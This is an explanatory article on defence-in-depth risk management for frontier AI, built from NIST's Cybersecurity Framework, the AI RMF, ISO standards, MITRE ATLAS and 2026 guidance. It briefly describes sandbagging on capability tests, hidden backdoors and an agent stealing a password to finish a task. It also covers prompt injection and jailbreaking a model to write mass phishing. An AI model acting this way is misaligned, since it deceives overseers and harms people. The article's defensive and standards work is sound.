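# Layered Risk Management for Frontier AI: Adapting the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and ISO Standards

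## Defence in depth and the NIST and ISO frameworks

Layered risk management for frontier AI means using several safeguards at once to control the dangers of the most capable AI models, and choosing and checking those safeguards by methods already used in other fields. Proposals for it draw mainly on documents from two organizations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a voluntary list of security outcomes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards, many of them jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

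"Frontier AI" covers the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which a frontier model exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read strictly, this means a model stops qualifying on the day of its release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) drops the comparison with existing models but keeps the generality, defining these as systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. This generality makes risk management difficult. The maker of an infusion pump can write down what the pump is for, but the maker of a general-purpose model cannot list all its uses and so cannot list all the ways it might do harm.

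### Safeguards in layers

The basic argument for defence in depth is that one safeguard can't be trusted to cover every danger if nobody can list them all. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term for an arrangement of independent and redundant layers in which "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon", and Ee and colleagues adopt that wording for AI. Similar ideas in other fields include the Swiss cheese model in aviation safety and the web of prevention in biosecurity.

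On 23 January 1961, a B-52 bomber on a routine flight went into an uncontrolled spin over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and began to break up, releasing two nuclear bombs. One of them started its detonation process. The fall disengaged one of its four safety mechanisms and the break-up of the aircraft made two more useless, so only a single low-voltage switch prevented the detonation. Ee and colleagues present the accident as a warning against relying on one layer of defence, or even a handful. It could also be seen as a success for layering, since the bomb might well have gone off without that last switch. Either way, the four mechanisms gave much less protection than their number suggests, because one accident disabled three of them.

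Engineers in nuclear power commonly ask for three properties in a set of layers:

- **Independence.** No single event should defeat several layers. At Fukushima Daiichi the tsunami disabled external power lines, emergency generators and several backup batteries together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Waterproofing some of the equipment, or moving it uphill, would have separated them.
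- **Diversity.** The layers should differ in design, so that an unknown flaw in one type of equipment does not run through all of them. A plant might pair a motor-driven pump with a steam-powered one, or buy from two manufacturers.
- **Redundancy.** There should be backups, so that the loss of one component is survivable. Fukushima had plenty of these, which is why redundancy without independence offers so little comfort.

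The principles of nuclear safety transfer to AI better than its specific measures do. A reactor has a safe state to return to, shutdown, and most plants follow a few well-studied designs whose accidents unfold in a familiar order. AI systems vary far more. They are also software, and Ee and colleagues point out that engineers can estimate how often hardware will fail but have much less evidence for estimating how often a software safeguard will. The researchers therefore looked to cybersecurity, rather than nuclear safety, for a model.

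### The Cybersecurity Framework and the control catalogue

NIST (2024) published version 2.0 of the CSF in February 2024. Earlier versions were titled as frameworks for critical infrastructure, but this one is for organisations of any size and sector. It has six functions, divided into 22 categories and 106 subcategories. In practice, people work with the subcategories, each of which describes in one line an outcome that a well-run organisation should have achieved.

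| Function | What its outcomes concern | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Strategy, roles, policy, oversight, suppliers | 31 |
| Identify | Knowledge of assets, threats and weaknesses | 21 |
| Protect | Access control, training, data and platform security, resilience | 22 |
| Detect | Monitoring and the analysis of suspicious events | 11 |
| Respond | Managing, investigating, reporting and containing incidents | 13 |
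| Recover | Restoring systems and keeping people informed | 8 |

A code such as PR.AA-05 gives the function (Protect), the category (identity management, authentication and access control) and a number. The list is not in order of importance or sequence. An organisation works on all six functions at the same time. Govern is in the middle because decisions made under it guide the other five.

NIST states that the CSF's outcomes are not a checklist of actions, so a bank and a hospital may reach the same outcome by different means. An organisation applies the CSF by writing a profile. Its Current Profile records which outcomes it achieves now and to what extent, and its Target Profile records the ones it wants. The organisation then writes an action plan to close the gap between the two. Several organisations can also share a Community Profile, a published baseline for one sector, technology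 or type of threat. This is the useful kind of profile for AI, because it lets specialists add priorities and guidance for a new technology without rewriting the framework.

A control catalogue works one level further down, listing specific technical or organisational safeguards called controls. The standard US catalogue is NIST's Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Ee and colleagues count about 1,000 controls in it, grouped into twenty families. Federal agencies must use the catalogue for their information systems, but it is optional for companies. NIST compares it to a toolbox, which seems fair because it does not determine which controls a particular system needs.

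The two documents meet on the subject of who may touch what. Subcategory PR.AA-05 describes an organisation that sets access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, and follows two principles, least privilege and separation of duties. In the catalogue each principle is a control of its own:

- Under AC-6, least privilege, users and the software processes acting for them get only the access that their tasks require. Ten enhancements go further. One is to log every use of a privileged function, another to review privileges at an interval that the organisation fills in.
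- Under AC-5, separation of duties, the staff who administer access control do not also administer the audit.

A single line of the CSF can correspond to a page or more of the catalogue. NIST publishes tables that map the CSF to the catalogue, but warns against treating mapped items as equivalent because the mappings are not always one-to-one. Specialists can also write a control overlay for one kind of system, which selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them.

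The catalogue also includes a software version of the nuclear principle of independence. One enhancement, for information flow between security domains, is to use redundant and independent content filters. NIST explains that independent filters have different code bases and supporting libraries, such as two image filters that use different vendors' libraries. A second copy of the same filter would not protect against a bug in the first.

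### The AI Risk Management Framework, and a new official word for AI

NIST also has a framework for AI itself, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). It has the same build as the CSF, with functions, categories and subcategories, and it is voluntary too. The object is different. The CSF concerns the security of an organisation's own systems and data, while the AI RMF covers what an AI system might do to its users and to everyone else. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out four functions:

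- **Govern** covers the culture, roles and policies that the other three depend on.
- **Map** establishes what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, in enough detail for a first decision on whether to build or deploy it at all.
- **Measure** covers testing the system and tracking its risks, before deployment and regularly afterwards.
- **Manage** is where the organisation acts on what it has found.

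Some of the outcomes are demanding. To meet Measure 2.6, a developer must demonstrate that its AI system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it says it will accept. But each organisation sets its own tolerance under Map 1.5, so two developers could meet Measure 2.6 with very different products. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, with twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions. NIST is revising the AI RMF.

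The newest US documents mostly avoid the word AI. Since autumn 2026, federal agencies have written "super intelligence", or SI, instead. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), an October guide from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, was co-written by NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. In the research literature, "superintelligence" usually means a machine far beyond human ability, but the official term is much broader. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) applies it to the ordinary AI systems that banks use for credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service.

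Older titles still use "AI" rather than "SI", which can confuse newcomers, although both terms refer to the same systems. NIST's general web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name, and its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), links to a federal "AI Action Plan".

### The ISO standards

ISO 31000 gives guidelines for managing any type of risk in any organisation. The current edition dates from 2018, and a third is at the committee draft stage. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000's risk management process to AI.

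ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are management-system standards. They set requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, and an outside body can certify that the organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security and belongs to a larger family of documents on that subject (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers the management of AI. According to Dhiman, the two standards share a clause structure and a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, so a company that already runs one can fit the other into it. ISO/IEC 42001 has an annex of 38 controls under nine objectives, but it does not define which risks are too high to accept, so that limit has to come from context, contracts or the law.

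ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, whereas ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. Ziosi and colleagues take the order of their steps from ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 but give Guide 51 priority on content, because they believe protecting human life comes first with frontier AI.

### One risk in two forms

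The theft of a model's weights shows how differently the two families work. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor it.

The developer identifies the outcomes under the CSF's Protect function that apply to the weights. PR.DS-01 covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data, and PR.AA-05 covers access permissions. Suppose every researcher's account can read the weight files. The developer records this in the Current Profile, specifies in the Target Profile that only a few named processes may read them, and uses the action plan to close the gap. The developer then selects safeguards from the catalogue, which include AC-6 again and SC-28, a control on information at rest that CSF Tools' *SC-28* reproduces. SC-28 has a blank for the information to protect, which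 the developer fills in with "model weights". The result is a list of conditions that the developer can mark as met or unmet.

The ISO process ends in a decision about an amount of risk. Ziosi and colleagues divide it into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. With invented figures it might run as follows:

1. In planning, the developer sets its criterion: it will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a criminal group steals the weights.
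2. In identification, it names the ways this could happen, such as a bribed employee or a compromised supplier, along with the controls already in place and the likely consequences.
3. In analysis, it estimates likelihood and severity, and arrives at a chance of 1 in 200 per year.
4. In evaluation, it compares the two numbers. The risk is five times what it said it would accept.
5. In mitigation, it adds safeguards and estimates again, until the figure falls below the criterion or the developer gives up the plan.

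Each framework has a gap that the other can help fill. A developer could meet every outcome under NIST's Protect function and still not know whether its safeguards would stop a foreign intelligence service. The ISO steps don't list safeguards, so a developer could follow them all and never think of separating duties. The results of the five steps are also only as reliable as the estimate in the third, and the invented example assumes a number for that estimate.

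The CSF and the ISO standards overlap somewhat. A handful of the CSF's 106 subcategories cover risk tolerance and recording the likelihood and impact of threats, and ISO/IEC 42001 has an annex of controls. The CSF's Recover function, which covers restoring assets and operations after an incident, is less suited to the theft of model weights than some of its other functions. A thief who copies the weights leaves the developer's own copy intact, so there may be nothing to restore, and a backup cannot retrieve the stolen copy.

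### Why people adapted these frameworks

Despite misfits of this kind, there are reasons to adapt existing frameworks rather than write a new one for frontier AI, and some are practical. Companies already have security teams and risk processes that use these documents, and NIST argues that treating AI risks alongside an organisation's other risks gives a more integrated result and saves effort. Otherwise, according to Dhiman, companies tend to run certification, internal risk management and legal compliance as separate tracks, each with its own inventory and duplicate controls. There is also a long literature on risk management and system safety to build on, and Ziosi and colleagues note that its application to frontier AI is still limited.

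Ee and colleagues also argue that cybersecurity resembles frontier AI more than most safety fields do, because both change quickly, it is uncertain what will go wrong, and adversaries look for weak points. When they wrote, defenders were sorting through about 20,000 newly disclosed software vulnerabilities a year. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders linked to Russia used a software supplier's update process to get past standard defences and infect 18,000 companies. Outcomes such as monitoring and access control help even against new kinds of attack, and they remain useful when the underlying technology changes.

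People who favour building on existing frameworks admit that these don't fully cover general-purpose AI. Ziosi and colleagues observe that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 were largely developed before general-purpose AI and mainly address narrow systems. Dhiman finds that the AI RMF's generative AI profile and the general controls of ISO/IEC 42001 deal only partially with general-purpose models and autonomous agents. Cybersecurity also never settled on one way of arranging its layers. Some practitioners sort controls into physical, technical and administrative categories, while others follow an intruder's path from the outer network to the data. Ee and colleagues see this variety as a sensible response to a changing threat, though they grant that it is easy to read as an industry-wide failure. Their proposal, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore offers developers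 more than one way to choose their layers.

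## Three ways to choose the layers

Ee and colleagues give developers three ways to choose the layers, all taken from cybersecurity. The functional approach starts from the kinds of activity that any risk programme needs, the lifecycle approach from the phases a model passes through, and the threat-based approach from the methods attackers use. They advise starting with the functional approach, mainly because NIST had already written most of the material for it, and adding the others as someone works them out in detail.

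The approaches address breadth before depth, because a developer must know which kinds of defence it lacks before it can decide where several independent defences are worthwhile. For example, ten safeguards against model theft would not stop a customer from using the model to design a pathogen.

### Why cybersecurity and not nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers arrange their layers in the order an accident unfolds. In 1996 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency set out five levels. Conservative design prevents abnormal operation, and control systems catch it if it happens. Engineered safety features then handle the accidents designers planned for, further measures limit severe ones, and off-site emergency teams deal with any radioactive release. Engineers know where the next barrier should go because reactor accidents usually follow the same order, but a stolen model, a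 disinformation campaign and a failure in a bank's software have no common order.

The nearest equivalent in cybersecurity is the set of layers along an intruder's path from the outer network to the data. These layers depended on a stable perimeter, much of which disappeared when companies moved their systems to the cloud and staff began working from home on their own laptops. Security teams had to add "zero trust", a design in which no user or device gets access just because of where it sits on the network. Ee and colleagues conclude that layers tied to one architecture don't last. AI architectures also change quickly. The leading system in 2016 was AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017.

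Developers also have to decide how strong the layers should be. A frontier developer may face foreign intelligence services, and for that kind of adversary NIST has a stricter document than the CSF, Special Publication 800-172, which assumes that a determined intruder will get in. Its measures fall into three groups: architecture that is hard to penetrate, operations that limit the damage, and systems that survive it. They include varying a system's components so that malicious code cannot spread through all of them, and feeding the intruder misleading information. Ee and colleagues think some frontier systems may need protection closer to this level, but they don't want it for every model. They point to Anthropic's tiered safety levels as one way to strengthen safeguards as the danger increases.

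### Layers by function

A developer that follows the functional approach goes through three steps:

1. It adopts the AI RMF as its list of the kinds of defence it should have.
2. It picks out the subcategories that matter most for severe harm.
3. It puts several independent measures under each of those.

NIST wrote the AI RMF for organisations in every sector and for concerns that include privacy and fairness, so it doesn't give catastrophic harm special priority. The priorities for step two therefore have to come from another source. Ee and colleagues took them from a draft by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. In the revised version, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) list nine high-priority steps as the minimum they expect of anyone who uses the profile.

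| What the developer does | AI RMF subcategory |
|---|---|
| Decides at each major stage whether to go ahead, using the results of the other eight steps | Manage 1.1 |
| Takes on the risk work that it has the information and ability to do, or can do much better than others in the supply chain | Govern 2.1 |
| Sets risk-tolerance thresholds | Map 1.5 |
| Identifies foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, and their impacts | Map 1.1 |
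| Identifies whether the model could lead to severe or catastrophic harm | Map 5.1 |
| Tests the model with red teams, who attack it to find its weaknesses | Measure 1.1 |
| Tracks important risks even when it cannot yet measure them | Measure 1.1 and 3.2 |
| Adds controls such as independent audits, gradual scale-up and staged release | Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Reports risk factors to downstream developers, regulators, users and affected communities | Govern 4.2 |

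The nine steps cover only eleven of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. The rule under Govern 2.1 is probably the most useful for general-purpose models. It makes the model's developer responsible for inspecting the training data and running large-scale tests for dangerous capabilities, because a small company that builds a tutoring app on the model can do neither. Under Map 1.5, Barrett and colleagues cite NIST's advice that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage them. This is strong advice for a voluntary framework, though the developer still decides when a risk counts as catastrophic.

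Under Map 5.1, the profile lists factors that could make harm severe. They include familiar ones, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and correlated failure, where one flawed model underlies many products and fails in all of them together, a common-cause failure on the scale of a whole economy. The 2025 version adds several risks, including sandbagging, when a model does worse on a test for hazardous capabilities than it could, and hidden backdoors that may be intractable to remove from a trained model. Sandbagging is a problem for the whole scheme because a developer that bases its go/no-go decision on test results needs those results to reflect what the model can do. Barrett and colleagues left AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, on their list of issues for future versions.

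#### Map 1.1 through the three steps

Ee and colleagues illustrate the method with Map 1.1. In NIST's wording, the organisation understands and documents the intended purposes of its AI system, the laws and norms that apply, the types of users, the settings of use and the possible effects on people and the planet. For a narrow product, this first step takes a lot of paperwork but can be completed.

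In step two, the developer prioritizes Map 1.1 and follows the Berkeley profile's interpretation of it, which is to identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses. Barrett and colleagues give the examples of mass-producing illegal content or disinformation and helping to spread weapons. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" limits what the developer has to consider, but it leaves a lot of room for argument about what someone should have foreseen.

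Depth comes in step three. Ee and colleagues suggest using several techniques for finding risks:

- scenario analysis, in which people think through how a misuse might unfold
- ready-made lists and typologies of risks
- the fishbone method, a diagram that works backwards from a harm to its possible causes

They then suggest having separate teams do the work independently and someone else attack the resulting analysis. Suppose one team uses a typology and lists phishing emails. Another starts from an emptied bank account and works backwards to a phone call in a cloned voice. A third asks how a fraudster would get round the safeguards the first two assumed. The developer ends up with a longer list than any one team would have made. It should spend more on this work as the stakes rise. If no adequate measure exists, it should invest in creating one and delay deployment until the measure is ready.

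The three ways of finding risks differ somewhat from layers in nuclear safety, where a backup pump runs when the main pump fails. All three add to the same list, so a misuse that every team overlooks may get no safeguard later. The teams therefore have to differ in what they are likely to overlook. This is hard to arrange inside one company, where they probably read the same threat reports and have used the same model.

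#### The trouble with priorities

The functional approach helps developers identify work that isn't tied to a particular threat or project phase, such as training staff or assigning responsibilities. It is less useful for deciding what to do first. Even with the Berkeley shortlist, "add risk-reduction controls" could mean almost anything, and in 2023 frontier AI had no counterpart to NIST's control catalogue.

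Counting the money or the number of measures that go into each function doesn't solve the problem either. Ee and colleagues warn against judging a function this way, since neither count shows whether the organisation achieved the outcome. In the 2022 fiscal year, for example, US civilian agencies spent 38.5% of their cybersecurity money on the CSF's Protect function and 3.1% on Recover. They might be neglecting recovery, or recovery might just cost less.

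The AI RMF can also have gaps. When Ee and colleagues sorted the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in 2023, they found no place in the framework for protecting model weights from thieves and insiders, so they referred that commitment to the CSF. A developer that used only the AI RMF in 2023 might therefore have left out one of the most basic safeguards and still thought its list complete. Barrett and colleagues now put weight protection under the framework's Measure 2.7.

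### Layers by phase of development

The lifecycle approach comes from software companies that no longer wanted to leave security fixes until the end of development. Microsoft made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory for its own staff in the early 2000s. A 2010 version has 16 practices and five core phases (requirements, design, implementation, verification and release), with staff training before them and incident response after. It assumes a project goes through the phases once. Most teams now release software continuously, so many have moved to DevSecOps, a looser method that builds security into a repeating loop of development and operation.

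For AI, Ee and colleagues adapt a lifecycle model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which NIST also uses. They add alignment (further training that steers a model towards intended behaviour) and staged release.

| Phase | Safety and security work |
|---|---|
| Plan scope and design architecture | Document the expected capabilities, assess impacts for the first time, set requirements for later go/no-go decisions, and have outside experts review the safety plans |
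| Collect and process data | Filter out harmful material and check for data that an attacker has tampered with |
| Train and align model | Train on a secure computing cluster, limit access to the weights, and fine-tune the model's behaviour |
| Evaluate, iterate and mitigate | Test inside and outside the company, fix what the tests reveal, and coordinate a delay or countermeasures if the fixes aren't enough |
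| Staged deployment | Release to trusted users first, assess risk before each significant step, and be willing not to release |
| Operate and monitor | Watch for anomalies, misuse and effects on society, restrict access if necessary, and keep fine-tuning |

#### Moving the work earlier

Engineers call moving safety work to an earlier phase "shifting left" because project diagrams usually run from left to right. They usually do it to save money, because a builder who finds defective steel rods after finishing a skyscraper will spend far more fixing the problem than one who tested them on delivery. Some attacks also do their damage early, as when an adversary poisons the training data before anyone evaluates the model. And some early decisions persist. The computer scientist Tony Hoare called the null pointer, a programming feature he invented in the 1960s, a "billion dollar mistake" because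 attackers exploited it for decades.

Ee and colleagues thought most AI policy proposals in 2023 relied on testing a finished model and patching the problems found. They expected this to get harder as models became more complex, and looked for measures developers could take earlier.

Ee and colleagues' most ambitious idea, for the planning phase, comes from aviation. For the most critical flight software, engineers trace every safety requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement, to check that no requirement is missed and no code is unexplained. Nobody can do this for a large neural network, because its behaviour isn't written in code that a person can read. They concede that adapting the method would take substantial innovation, and suggest looking at how engineers write behavioural requirements for self-driving cars. A developer could also restrict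 a model's uses from the outset, which would make the risks more predictable but give up some of the generality that makes the model valuable.

Data is more promising. Removing knowledge from a trained model is hard, so a developer may do better to keep dangerous material out of the training data. OpenAI removed graphic and explicit images from the training set of its image generator DALL-E, and erotic text from that of GPT-4. Ee and colleagues propose doing the same with research on creating or enhancing pathogens, but they caution that a capable model may still work out harmful answers from what remains.

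For the training phase, they mostly want research funding. They cite an estimate that 10–15% of AI funding from the US National Science Foundation's computing directorate went to "trustworthy AI", a label that also covers fairness and privacy. They think there could be more.

Shifting left works best when the designers know in advance what they want to prevent. With frontier models they often don't, because a new model may have dangerous abilities that its predecessors gave no sign of, and users go on finding new things to do with it after release. The later phases therefore have to stay strong. Ee and colleagues list corrections that a developer can make to a deployed model:

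- block or restrict particular users
- limit how often users can call the model
- switch off a capability or forbid a type of use
- shut the model down

Government bodies have since put more weight on this end of the lifecycle. In June, NIST (2026) published a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. Under the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, developers monitor for unexpected activity while they are still training and evaluating an agent, whereas Ee and colleagues had put anomaly monitoring in the last phase. Agents can act on real systems before they are deployed, so monitoring has had to move earlier in the lifecycle as well.

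#### Work that belongs to no phase

A developer that plans by phase can overlook work that runs through every phase, such as protecting the model weights. The lifecycle places access limits in the training phase, but a thief can also copy the weights during evaluation or two years after release. Insider security, public disclosure and general oversight also span every phase. If each phase has its own team and task list, no team may end up responsible for this work.

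The phases also cover only the developer's own activities. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, outside programmers were using it to build autonomous agents that OpenAI had neither designed nor tested. Ee and colleagues want developers to plan explicitly for what other people will do with a model, particularly in the later phases. In 2023 there was also no agreed list of activities for each phase, so two developers could both follow the lifecycle and do quite different things.

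### Layers by threat

Security analysts describe attackers by their tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as obtaining login credentials. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, such as forging the digital tickets that many company networks use for logins. A procedure is the specific way one attacker carries out the technique.

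The standard collection of attack techniques is ATT&CK, a public database run by the US non-profit MITRE. In 2023 it had over 300 techniques under 14 tactics, and MITRE updates it twice a year from published reports of attacks. A government agency worried about a Russian group can look up the group's known techniques, simulate an attack with them and see which ones its own defences detect. ATT&CK's tactics are in no fixed order, unlike the older "kill chain", which describes an attack as seven steps that the defender can interrupt at any point. Real attackers skip steps and go back, and Ee and colleagues think a fixed sequence is too simple for the variety of attacks on AI.

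MITRE also runs ATLAS, a counterpart for attacks on machine learning systems. Ee and colleagues treat it as the starting point, but in 2023 they had two criticisms of it.

The categories came almost unchanged from ATT&CK. Its tactics reflect espionage campaigns, which may spend months getting into a network, settling in and hiding. But prompt injection uses specially written input to make a model produce output it shouldn't, and anyone with access to a chatbot can try it without breaking into a network. Ee and colleagues suggest tactics that machine learning engineers would recognise, such as compromising the training pipeline or bypassing guardrails. They would also consider renaming "exfiltration", the removal of data from a network, as model theft or replication. An attacker can sometimes reproduce a model by questioning it, which tools that look for large outgoing files won't detect.

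The other complaint was that nearly everything in ATLAS was about harm to the AI system, with a single broad technique covering harm to anyone else. Ee and colleagues therefore propose two collections. "Effect on model" covers ways of manipulating a model, and "Effect on world" covers ways of using a model against other people and systems, either after manipulating it or because its safeguards were too weak.

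A single crime can involve effects on both the model and the world. For example, someone tricks a model into ignoring its restrictions and then has it write personalised phishing emails to ten thousand people. The developer can defend against the trick, but defence against the emails depends partly on banks, email providers and the recipients. This is why Ee and colleagues see the second collection as defence in depth for society as well as for one company. Under a tactic such as running offensive cyber campaigns, they would list techniques like phishing at scale, malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection, and agents that look for vulnerabilities on their own.

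Criminals could also use such a collection. If attacks are easy to copy and the weaknesses hard to fix, publication helps attackers more than defenders, so Ee and colleagues recommend restricting access, perhaps to members of the Frontier Model Forum. Software companies already do something similar when they share a vulnerability privately and publish it after a delay. With restricted access, however, many of the people who would have to defend against effects on the world might never see the list.

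#### Harm without an attacker

Threat-based planning leaves out any harm that has no adversary behind it, such as mass unemployment or a critical system failing because its AI component was unreliable.

It is less clear what to do about an AI agent that breaks its limits by itself. Ee and colleagues count autonomous AI systems that pursue their own goals among the possible adversaries. NIST, NSA and CISA instead define an AI control incident as one in which neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to do what it did. An agent that steals a password to finish its task faster might set off the same alarm as a human intruder, so a list of techniques can still help the people monitoring it. But a defender who starts by asking who would want to attack, and why, may overlook the agent.

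Even a list of techniques that real attackers use doesn't tell an organisation which defence to buy. In a 2020 survey of security staff at 325 large and medium-sized companies in the UK, the US and Australia, 81% of the companies used ATT&CK but only 57% of respondents found it helpful for finding gaps in their security tools. Forty-five per cent said it didn't work well with their security products, and 43% had trouble matching the events they saw to its techniques. MITRE also doesn't rank the techniques by importance, since that depends on the organisation. Companies had these problems in a field with decades of attack data, and a developer planning against attacks on frontier models has less data.

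### The seven recommendations by late 2026

In 2023, much of the material for the three approaches did not exist yet, and Ee and colleagues ended their paper with seven requests for others to produce it.

| | Recommendation | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree on which AI RMF categories matter most for frontier developers | NIST or the Frontier Model Forum |
| 2 | Write a detailed catalogue of controls for frontier AI | NIST or an industry body |
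| 3 | Write a detailed lifecycle framework with activities for each phase | Frontier Model Forum, NIST |
| 4 | Pursue research that moves safety work earlier | Developers, philanthropists, government funders |
| 5 | Restructure and expand ATLAS for attacks on frontier models | MITRE, Frontier Model Forum, developers |
| 6 | Build a common taxonomy of attacks that use frontier models | MITRE, Frontier Model Forum, developers |
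| 7 | Assess the effects of frontier AI on the ten most vulnerable National Critical Functions | CISA |

#### Attacks on models

The clearest progress is on attacks against models (recommendation 5), and much of it has come from NIST. The work began before the proposal with *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a first draft that NIST replaced in 2023. Four of the draft's five authors worked at MITRE.

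*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025 edition) classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the lifecycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It sorts attacks on generative AI into five classes: attacks on availability, attacks on integrity, attacks on privacy, misuse, and supply-chain attacks. Each type of attack has an identifier, so that two companies can be sure they mean the same thing. Prompt injection is NISTAML.018 and appears in four of the five classes, because an attacker can use it to disable a system, corrupt its output, extract private data or get round restrictions on misuse.

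Vassilev and colleagues cover much of what Ee and colleagues wanted, including poisoned training data and bypassed guardrails, in terms that machine learning engineers use. They sort attacks mainly by the property that the attacker violates, whereas ATLAS sorts them by what the attacker is trying to do at each point. They also describe defences and their limits, which should help address the complaint that lists of techniques don't lead to safeguards. They leave out flaws that cause failures without an attacker, and they don't recommend how much risk to accept.

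The 2025 edition had less than a page on agent security. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft that focuses on attacks against agents and how to defend against them, with a separate index of these attacks. Comments are open until 18 December, so the classification may still change. Ee and colleagues had noted more than three years earlier that programmers were already building agents on GPT-4.

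MITRE has also been adding AI attacks to its general database, ATT&CK. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, includes prompt injection and the theft of information through AI agents, according to the Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*. Security teams that already check their defences against ATT&CK will now find some AI attacks there without searching a second database.

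#### Attacks that use models

There is now much more evidence than in 2023 about attacks that use models (recommendation 6), at least on hacking. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examined 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, to see how well existing security frameworks still work. This is the kind of real-world record Ee and colleagues wanted a taxonomy to draw on, although it comes from a single company and includes only people it caught.

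*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, suggests that AI does not call for new categories. It describes attackers who use AI agents to automate parts of their operations. By November, CISA had responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA reports that the tools make intrusions faster and more numerous but do not change the attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures, or the vulnerabilities they target. It advises organisations to keep applying defence in depth, starting with familiar measures such as prompt patching and least privilege.

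If CISA is right, a separate taxonomy of AI-enabled hacking may be unnecessary, because ATT&CK already describes the techniques. But the attacker's speed still matters to the choice of layers. A defence that relies on a person reading an alert the next morning is weaker when the attacker can finish overnight, even with old techniques. CISA's finding also concerns only hacking. Ee and colleagues wanted the taxonomy to cover disinformation and biological weapons too, and the case for new categories is stronger there because ATT&CK does not cover them.

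#### Priorities, controls and the rest

For priorities (recommendation 1), developers have the Berkeley shortlist and NIST's profile for generative AI. Barrett and colleagues have worked actions from NIST's profile into their own. Ee and colleagues asked for a consensus led by NIST or the industry, which a university group cannot declare, but the Berkeley shortlist has given developers a usable place to start since 2023. The Berkeley group has also tried out its guidance retrospectively on existing models.

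For the catalogue of controls (recommendation 2), NIST has turned to control overlays for AI systems, which make a second catalogue unnecessary.

It is less clear what happened to the other three. Parts of a lifecycle framework exist, including the October practices on training and evaluation. NIST also plans to update its incident response guidelines and explore new resources for model developers, after a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. These efforts mostly concern detecting and handling problems, and do less for the planning and data phases where Ee and colleagues wanted the extra effort.

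The National Critical Functions (recommendation 7) are activities, such as supplying water, whose failure would seriously harm the country. Ee and colleagues used the example of a study by the research organisation RAND, which assessed how climate change might affect 27 of the 55 functions by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They thought AI moved too fast for such long forecasts and asked for a horizon of five to ten years, with a review every one or two. On that schedule, an assessment from early 2024 would already be due for its second revision. That revision could draw on the intrusions that CISA has been responding to at critical infrastructure organisations.

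## Adding AI to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

An organisation that already uses the CSF can extend its security programme to AI, but it needs to know which of the 106 outcomes change when some of its systems and some of its attackers rely on AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) aims to identify these changes. It is a Community Profile, like those NIST has written for manufacturers, financial firms and telecommunications companies.

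NIST released the document, also known as IR 8596, on 16 December 2025 as a preliminary draft, one stage before what it calls the initial public draft. Staff at NIST and MITRE wrote it, and NIST (2025) counted more than 6,500 people in the community it consulted.

### How the profile is built

The profile keeps the CSF's functions, categories and subcategories and adds columns beside them. Three of the columns are "focus areas":

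- Secure concerns the AI systems that an organisation builds or buys, along with their data, suppliers and infrastructure.
- Defend concerns the use of AI in the organisation's own security work, such as sorting through alerts, and the new risks that this brings.
- Thwart concerns attackers who use AI, for example to clone a voice or to run several stages of an intrusion with agents.

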